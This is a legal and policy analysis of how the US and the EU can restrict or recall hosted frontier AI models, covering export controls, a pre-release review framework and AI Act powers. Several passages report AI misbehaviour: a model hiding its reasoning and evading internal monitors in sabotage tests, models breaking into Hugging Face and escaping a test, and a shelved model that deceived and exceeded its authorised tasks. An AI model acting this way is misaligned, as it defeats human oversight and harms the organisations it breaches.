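The department could argue that its cloud opinions are only advice and that AI has made them outdated. A foreign customer who rented a computer in 2009 still had to know how to attack a network with it, whereas a customer of an unguarded Mythos 5 rents that skill too. Reddie similarly argues that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology." This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is less helpful for interpreting the existing law, which controls the transfer of items and has long left cloud services alone.

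The government has a better reply based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company that answers enough prompts may gradually hand over the technology this way. The department could quote Anthropic's own complaints about distillation.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a determined expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, an answer should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

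The comparison is useful but covers only half of the order, because the exclusion applies to foreigners inside the United States, while BIS has long treated sending object code abroad as an export. For users abroad, a simpler answer is that distillation takes a huge number of prompts. The risk of distillation could justify limits on accounts that collect answers in bulk, but it is a poor reason to treat a single question from a Canadian lawyer as an export of the model.

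The access theory is also hard to reconcile with an exception in the EAR. Under § 734.7, the regulations do not cover software that its maker has published, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this gives Anthropic a plausible defense. The exception would not ordinarily apply to Fable 5, because nobody outside Anthropic may download it. But if every answer releases the model, Anthropic had been releasing it to anyone with an account for three days, which looks somewhat like publication. The government would have to argue that Anthropic had released the model without publishing it, and Anthropic's terms against copying might support that argument. The exception does not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

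Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay and Mayer Brown's analysis, both written with access to the letter's text, are more sceptical. Their reading seems better. The government might have defended a narrower order covering particular users or outputs, but an order covering all foreign use required a new meaning of "export".

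BIS has since regulated remote access differently, by restricting chip exports. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. A January chip rule (Federal Register, 2026) had already required certain buyers to screen their remote users.

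In both cases BIS controls remote use by putting a condition on hardware shipments, so it doesn't need to claim that remote use is an export. According to Wiley, the November rule narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the subject as chips and servers, so the rule doesn't settle anything about models. But if BIS believed that the June letter had changed the meaning of "export", the rule would have been an obvious occasion to say so.

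### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the power it assumed it had by adding "remote access" to the activities it can license under the 2018 Act, alongside exports. The text in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

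The bill would cover someone in Toronto using a hosted model whose weights are on a server in Virginia. It would also cover a Canadian using the model in New York, without relying on the deemed-export rule. The bill also amends the clause that lets BIS tell individual companies they need a licence, so a future letter like the one in June would have a much firmer basis.

The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval. Because this duty concerns regulations, it might not apply to a letter sent to one company.

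Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, told the House that the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition refers to "a foreign person" without limiting it to those countries. Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, although Baumgartner also mentioned access to tools for offensive hacking.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Two senators, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden, had introduced a companion bill in December. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for the bill on 25 June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown.

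The bill is also evidence about the current law. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that as the rules stand, export controls "do not apply to remote access of items." If Lawler was right, BIS had no power to issue the June order on the access theory. A court would not treat his statement as decisive, because members of Congress in 2026 cannot settle what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, says only that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access, which leaves room for BIS to argue that the bill merely clarifies an existing power. Cloud companies had built their compliance systems on Lawler's reading for nearly twenty years, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

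### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so even a perfectly targeted version of the order would have cut them off from the models.

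Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026, asking the judge to set the order aside. It said it would also seek an injunction to block the order in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers statute.

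Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled on its central question. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that question was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

Other challenges to export and technology restrictions have also ended after the government withdrew the restriction. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had dropped its policy of denying the company licences. The companies and users who challenged President Trump's 2020 orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat dropped their cases in 2021, after President Biden revoked the orders, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Courts can still decide a moot case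 if the challenged action was short-lived and is likely to affect the same party again. Legion might have argued this, since Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls.

A government that lifts its order within three weeks can usually avoid a ruling, unless a judge grants an emergency injunction first. The developer has the most at stake and could ask for an injunction on the first day, but it depends on the same officials for its next release. HSF Kramer concluded from Anthropic's experience that cooperating may bring faster and better results than suing. This may be sound advice for a single company, but following it leaves the limits of the government's power untested in court.

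### Other federal powers

The department had other laws to choose from. They differ in whether they could take an American hosted model from foreign users, and in whether they could take it from US citizens at home:

| Power | Foreign users | US citizens at home |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Only if access counts as an export | No |
| Entry on the export control list | Same problem, though it would clearly cover weights | No |
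| Emergency economic powers | Perhaps, but with a limit on controlling information | Only in dealings that involve a foreign interest |
| Executive Order 13873 | Very unlikely | Only for products linked to a foreign adversary |
| Defense Production Act | Possible in theory | Possible in theory |

An entry on the control list would at least be public and apply to every developer. The Biden administration created one for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry, but it did not formally remove the entry until November 2026. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for new technologies, to publish the technical thresholds that concern the government. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was likely to raise those concerns. But a listing only identifies the controlled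 item, and BIS would still have to show that using it remotely is an export.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act fits hosted services better. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, it lets the government block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already forbid some cloud services. However, the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", such as films and publications. Legion argued that this category includes Fable 5 and its answers. In 2020, federal judges blocked the TikTok ban partly because of this exemption. A court might treat working exploit code differently from a TikTok user's video, but a ban on the whole model would also stop a great deal of ordinary text. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

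Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, uses the same emergency powers to protect the country's information technology from foreign adversaries. It can affect US citizens at home. The Commerce Department used it to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and the government could try to ban a hosted Chinese model the same way. But the order deals with risky technology coming into the country, so it is poorly suited to keeping foreigners from using an American model.

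The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of these laws that does not depend on a foreign buyer, seller or user. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report safety tests. In theory, a president could allocate the computing capacity that runs a model to the military and leave none for the public.

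However, Congress wrote the law to secure supplies. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. In June the government was worried that too many people had the model, rather than about a shortage.

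None of these powers gives the government a clear way to take an American model from Americans. The June order cut Americans off only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. HSF Kramer report that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic becomes able to identify its users' nationalities reliably, it could obey another letter like Lutnick's by cutting off only foreigners, and American criminals could keep using the model.

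## What procedure has the White House built since?

The administration's procedure covers the weeks before a developer releases a model. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the June suspension, so it was not a response to it. The White House says agencies completed the framework the order required by the 1 August 2026 deadline, but it has not published the document. The publicly known parts cover testing new models and choosing who gets them first, and very little in them would help an official who had to recall a model already in use.

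### The text of the order

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and its threshold for covered frontier models, and to design a voluntary review process with developers. Agencies share benchmark results with developers only "as appropriate". The threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

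Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign laboratory could learn which skills American intelligence fears most. But secrecy also prevents developers from knowing in advance whether their next model will cross the threshold, so the review process lets them ask.

If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and the two sides can select the trusted partners who get it next. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Press accounts often describe them as coming before the public release, which may be later. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

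The order does not specify what happens on day 31. It lets officials examine the model, but not approve it, refuse it or list faults that the developer must fix. This is consistent with the order's clause against mandatory licensing. That clause limits only what agencies may set up under the same section, and a later clause preserves every power they already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls on 12 June without breaching the order's wording. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who kept a model for 45 days.

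To handle the large number of software flaws found by AI, the order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep teams from duplicating each other's scans, check that flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. This could help volunteer maintainers, who have received thousands of reports from Anthropic alone, many of them unverified. The order relies on criminal law to address misuse, and told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

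Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that the order gives no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The order mentions the director of CAISI's parent agency, but only as one of several officials to consult. The omission was odd because CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading developers, and within weeks the government needed it to test OpenAI's next model.

### GPT-5.6

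OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. Two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a few partners that the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June, reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

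OpenAI's own results give the comparison some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. The official threshold was not yet due, so "Mythos-like" was an informal judgement.

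The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI described its first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean officials chose the partners or only received a list of names. Axios' source spoke of approval, which implies more government control than OpenAI's description does. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

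CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected Axios' description, telling the outlet, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions on timing and scope belong entirely to the companies.

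*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light, which suggests the company did not see itself as free to choose. Altman told CNBC about the "many changes" but did not name any. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly. The review was fairly quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair because neither side has said what the government wanted changed.

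### What companies say is in the framework

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies had commented on a draft, but they could not scan or photograph the version at the meeting. They have since worked essentially from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Most public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from what unnamed participants remember.

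*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. One source summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can work with this because they talk to the officials concerned, but a smaller developer that wasn't invited to those talks has to guess whether its models are covered.

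During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices take part, rather than a single agency. They have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so reviewers see roughly what the public will get, including the safeguards. But if they find a serious problem, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned release.

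The framework also limits employees' access to a model under review, though the accounts don't make clear whose. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks it means the developer's own staff. That would be a significant restriction, because companies use new models internally before they sell them, and OpenAI models still in testing carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government gets access, so the rule may apply to officials instead.

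The framework exempts open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. The exemption is a large gap because nobody can recall downloaded weights, which makes review before release most valuable for the models the framework leaves out.

Its defenders reply that the open-weight models Washington worries about are mostly Chinese, and a voluntary American process could never cover them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. He is right about Chinese laboratories, but that doesn't explain why American open-weight developers are also exempt. Nolan writes that some of those developers see the exemption as a disadvantage,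 because customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

### Objections to the secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold it "baffling" and wrote that the country cannot regulate its most important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

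On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the review procedure's standards, structure and operational details. The letter, posted by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has signatories from both left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accept that national security may justify withholding some passages, and warn that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The request is modest, and the administration has not given a good reason to refuse it. The government could publish who conducts a review, how long it lasts and how a company can dispute the result without revealing any test questions.

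Allied governments have their own reasons to want the framework's text. It was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October, with the framework still unpublished, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The answer matters to Britain's AISI, which tests these models.

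The sources who described the framework to Axios also said it has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release. The Hugging Face break-in was such an incident, and companies had disclosed others by early August, so the drafters had recent examples to consider.

### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

A month after the framework was complete, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" cyber level on the company's own scale. GPT-5.6 had been below that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says a critical model, given suitable tools, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without human direction.

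Despite this, the government asked for no changes to Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). The day before the launch, Lutnick interviewed Altman on stage at a G20 meeting. Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

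The more dangerous model may have had the easier review because OpenAI had done in advance what officials asked for in June. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It gave Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned a version with extra cyber guardrails for paying ChatGPT users. Both versions block the most advanced cyber skills. Officials may also have been more lenient with a company that cooperated. Brockman and Altman were promoting a product when they described the review, and the government has published no findings to compare with their account.

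Astra also has a weakness that a cyber benchmark would probably miss. OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. A reviewer could treat this as a national security risk under the framework's loose definition, but the order's threshold covers only cyber capability.

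Anthropic promised on 30 June to give government evaluators early access to its significantly stronger models. Google said on 21 July that it had made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release. By the time officials presented the framework in August, all three leading American developers had shown the government unreleased models or promised to.

### The Accord and its deadlines

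In the autumn the administration turned its attention from testing models to how companies manage safety. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The first deadlines were set on 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

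These deadlines are public, which is an improvement on the framework. Their order is awkward because companies must choose their auditors a month before anyone has to specify the audit standards. A company that picks and pays its own auditor also has some influence over how tough the audit is, a familiar problem in financial accounting. Since the commitments are voluntary, missing a deadline does not by itself break the law.

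### Is this licensing under another name?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". Conner writes that officials now decide what standards a new frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. A licensing authority does the same, but Congress never created one. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the June suspension made the scheme compulsory by turning every later request into an implicit threat.

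The launch of GPT-5.6 fits this account quite well. Two weeks after Anthropic's models were suspended, OpenAI accepted a limit it openly disliked and waited for approval. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the suspension, so fear of export controls cannot be the whole explanation. Companies also have a commercial reason to take part, because none wants to be known for skipping a federal test shortly before a wave of attacks.

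Critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treated the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

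Legal commentators had split over the order before the suspension. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it should have been mandatory. The two objections can be reconciled, since a mandatory scheme created by Congress could include the public rules that Heath finds missing.

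Conner worries most about political favouritism. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Or it could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. Conner presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence that any has happened. The argument for taking them seriously is the administration's record, including its attempt to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and its order against "woke AI".

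The one real difference in treatment is that Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request, even though officials considered their models similar in capability. The reason could be favouritism, or it could be that GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to wait. Without published criteria, honest officials cannot show that they held both companies to the same standard.

The administration argues that companies decide for themselves and that reviews are short. It has a fair case on speed, since OpenAI waited less than two weeks for GPT-5.6 and reported no required changes to Astra. Its case on companies' freedom to decide is weaker, because no leading developer is known to have released a model against the government's wishes since June. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has also issued a reminder that the bureau has tools to use against holdouts, which makes refusing look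 even riskier. "De facto licensing" is a reasonable description for the few companies at the frontier, except that under a proper licensing system, they would know the criteria and could appeal.

### What the law permits

The administration is probably right that it cannot require companies to submit to a review. A month before the order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) found no suitable law that would let the president force developers to submit models for vetting. Courts would probably reject the strained readings needed to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934. Ball and Frazier read the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and doubt that it extends to making a company hand over a model.

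Under the proposal, CAISI would run a voluntary test lasting two or three weeks before a model's release. If the model turned out to endanger critical systems, CAISI would tell CISA. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could use an existing response fund to help state and local governments and private organisations strengthen their defences.

The White House adopted the voluntary part of Ball and Frazier's plan and changed much of the rest. They wanted objective evaluations that the public could read, but the order created a secret benchmark under the NSA. They proposed responding to a worrying result by helping defenders, without necessarily delaying the model, but the visible consequence for GPT-5.6 was a delay. If Ball and Frazier are right about the law, the government's legal leverage over a hosted model whose developer refuses a review comes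 mainly from export controls, and it is doubtful that those cover remote use.

### Who could order a withdrawal?

An official who wanted to pull a model tomorrow would need to know who may give the order, what they must find first and how long the order lasts. The documents so far give these answers:

| Document | Who may order withdrawal | On what finding | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody named | None | Not addressed |
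| Review framework, as companies describe it | Nobody named | None reported | None reported |
| Accord deadlines announced in December | Nobody named | None | Not addressed |
| Lutnick's letter of 12 June | Commerce secretary | Risk that foreign military intelligence gets the model | Until BIS changes the letter |
| Lutnick's letter of 30 June | Commerce secretary | Changed circumstances or a broken commitment | Not stated |

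The only recall terms are in letters to Anthropic, and they bind no other developer. The executive order's review process covers models "under development". If users found a technique that pushed a released model over the cyber threshold, the NSA director could perhaps designate that model as covered, but under the order this would have no consequence for a model already on the market. The unpublished framework might contain a recall step that nobody has mentioned, but it would be of limited use in an emergency because the companies that would have to follow it have no copy. The January standards for internal controls would be a natural place to require every company to be able to shut a model down quickly.

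NSPM-11, the June memorandum against vendors disabling AI systems that US forces depend on, covers cutoffs by a company, for instance in a contract dispute. But if the government recalled a dangerous hosted model that the armed forces also used, officials would have to decide whether military users should keep it. The June letters targeted foreigners, so this question did not arise until Anthropic had to shut everyone out.

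OpenAI has meanwhile stopped a model without a government order. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

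In this case there was a standard, a test result and a named executive who explained the decision, all of which the government's action in June lacked. The order's cyber benchmark also does not measure this kind of fault. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and can change either. It also acted before launch, when no customer depended on the model and stopping it meant only a delay.

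## Can other governments order a model off the market?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model within the EU. The Commission has not yet used this power. Other governments have cut off AI services that people were already using, sometimes within days. The best-known cases rested on privacy or content rules rather than on what a model could help an attacker do.

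### The EU's recall power, step by step

The power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, even if the company is based abroad. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that escalate:

1. The Commission's AI Office asks the provider for documents and information (Article 91).
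2. If these don't show whether the provider is following the rules, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts (Article 92). The office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
3. The office may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.
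4. The Commission can request measures, up to a recall (Article 93).
5. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it (Article 101).

A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyber offence, biological incidents and loss of control as examples, so the law is aimed at models like Mythos 5. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU as a whole, according to *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

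How much evidence a recall requires is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials demand mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The next clause, on restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", a test that applies to every measure in the article. On a literal reading, then, a recall needs less evidence than mitigation, even though it is the harshest measure. An EU court would probably reject that reading, because EU law generally requires authorities to choose the mildest measure that works, and a provider could easily challenge a recall made without an evaluation.

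Article 93 uses the word "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a large fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's calculation. (Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the Act's text puts those offences under the same 3% limit.) Article 93 does not describe any way to block a model directly, so the Commission depends on the provider to carry out the recall.

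The Act defines withdrawal as stopping a product from reaching the market, and recall as retrieving or disabling a product that people already have. Both definitions refer to AI systems, the finished products built on models. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall would have nearly the same effect, because the provider would block users in the EU and could leave access elsewhere unchanged. For an open-weight model, the Commission could only make the developer take down the download page.

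### What the Commission could do in an emergency

Working through all these steps could take months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, provides a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

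This route is unavailable when a model is dangerous but its provider has followed every rule. A provider could also challenge the route's legality, because the Act does not mention interim measures against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission adopted the regulation under clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a power to ban a model seems to go beyond such arrangements.

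If Amazon had taken its report on Fable 5 to Brussels under the present rules, the AI Office could have demanded Anthropic's test results and then access to the model. That access can include the weights and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are testing. To block Fable 5 the same day, officials would have needed evidence that Anthropic had breached a duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. One narrow bypass of heavily tested safeguards would be weak evidence of a breach.

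The Commission would also have had to give Anthropic its reasons, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not do in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows that the Act borrows its procedural rights from an EU regulation on product safety checks, which requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure. They must also normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, but can act without waiting in an emergency. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents they are based on. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. An order stays in force during a court challenge unless the judges suspend it.

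### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

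On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier what the Act could do about a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

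OpenAI and Anthropic received their own requests for information in October, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and, in a similar incident, an Anthropic model got out of a test and gained access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had "only sent requests for information", a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

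It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during a test, because it exempts research and some lawyers think that exemption includes testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The second view is more persuasive if the company later sells the model, because a break-in during testing is evidence about the product. It is weaker if the company never releases the model, but in that case the Commission would have nothing to recall.

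Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, not a recall. The July rules let the Commission use its other powers without opening proceedings.

The office may have more trouble with staffing than with the law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar number for AI safety staff. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 could investigate one urgent case, but it could hardly keep testing every frontier model on sale in Europe.

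The EU's access to the models has at least improved. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in the spring the Commission could only ask Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that Regnier promised to secure access "if needed" once the powers took effect. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The official text as of 27 July shows no change to Articles 92 and 93. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). This grace period does not cover Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

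### Services that governments have cut off

Four governments restricted an AI service in five well-known cases between 2023 and January 2026:

| Case | Legal basis | Duration | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU privacy law (GDPR) | About four weeks | Better privacy notices, a way to object to training on personal data, an age check |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | GDPR | No end date | None set while the authority investigated |
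| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | About ten weeks, new downloads only | Changes to how the company handled and exported personal data |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Ministerial rules on illegal online content | About three weeks | Written commitments from X, with further checks |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act | 12 days | Safeguards against illegal images |

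Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which was not a ban on the model itself, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. On 11 April the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to change, most of it by the end of the month, and ChatGPT was back on 28 April. Both sides knew what would end the suspension, whereas Anthropic had to work that out in negotiations in June 2026.

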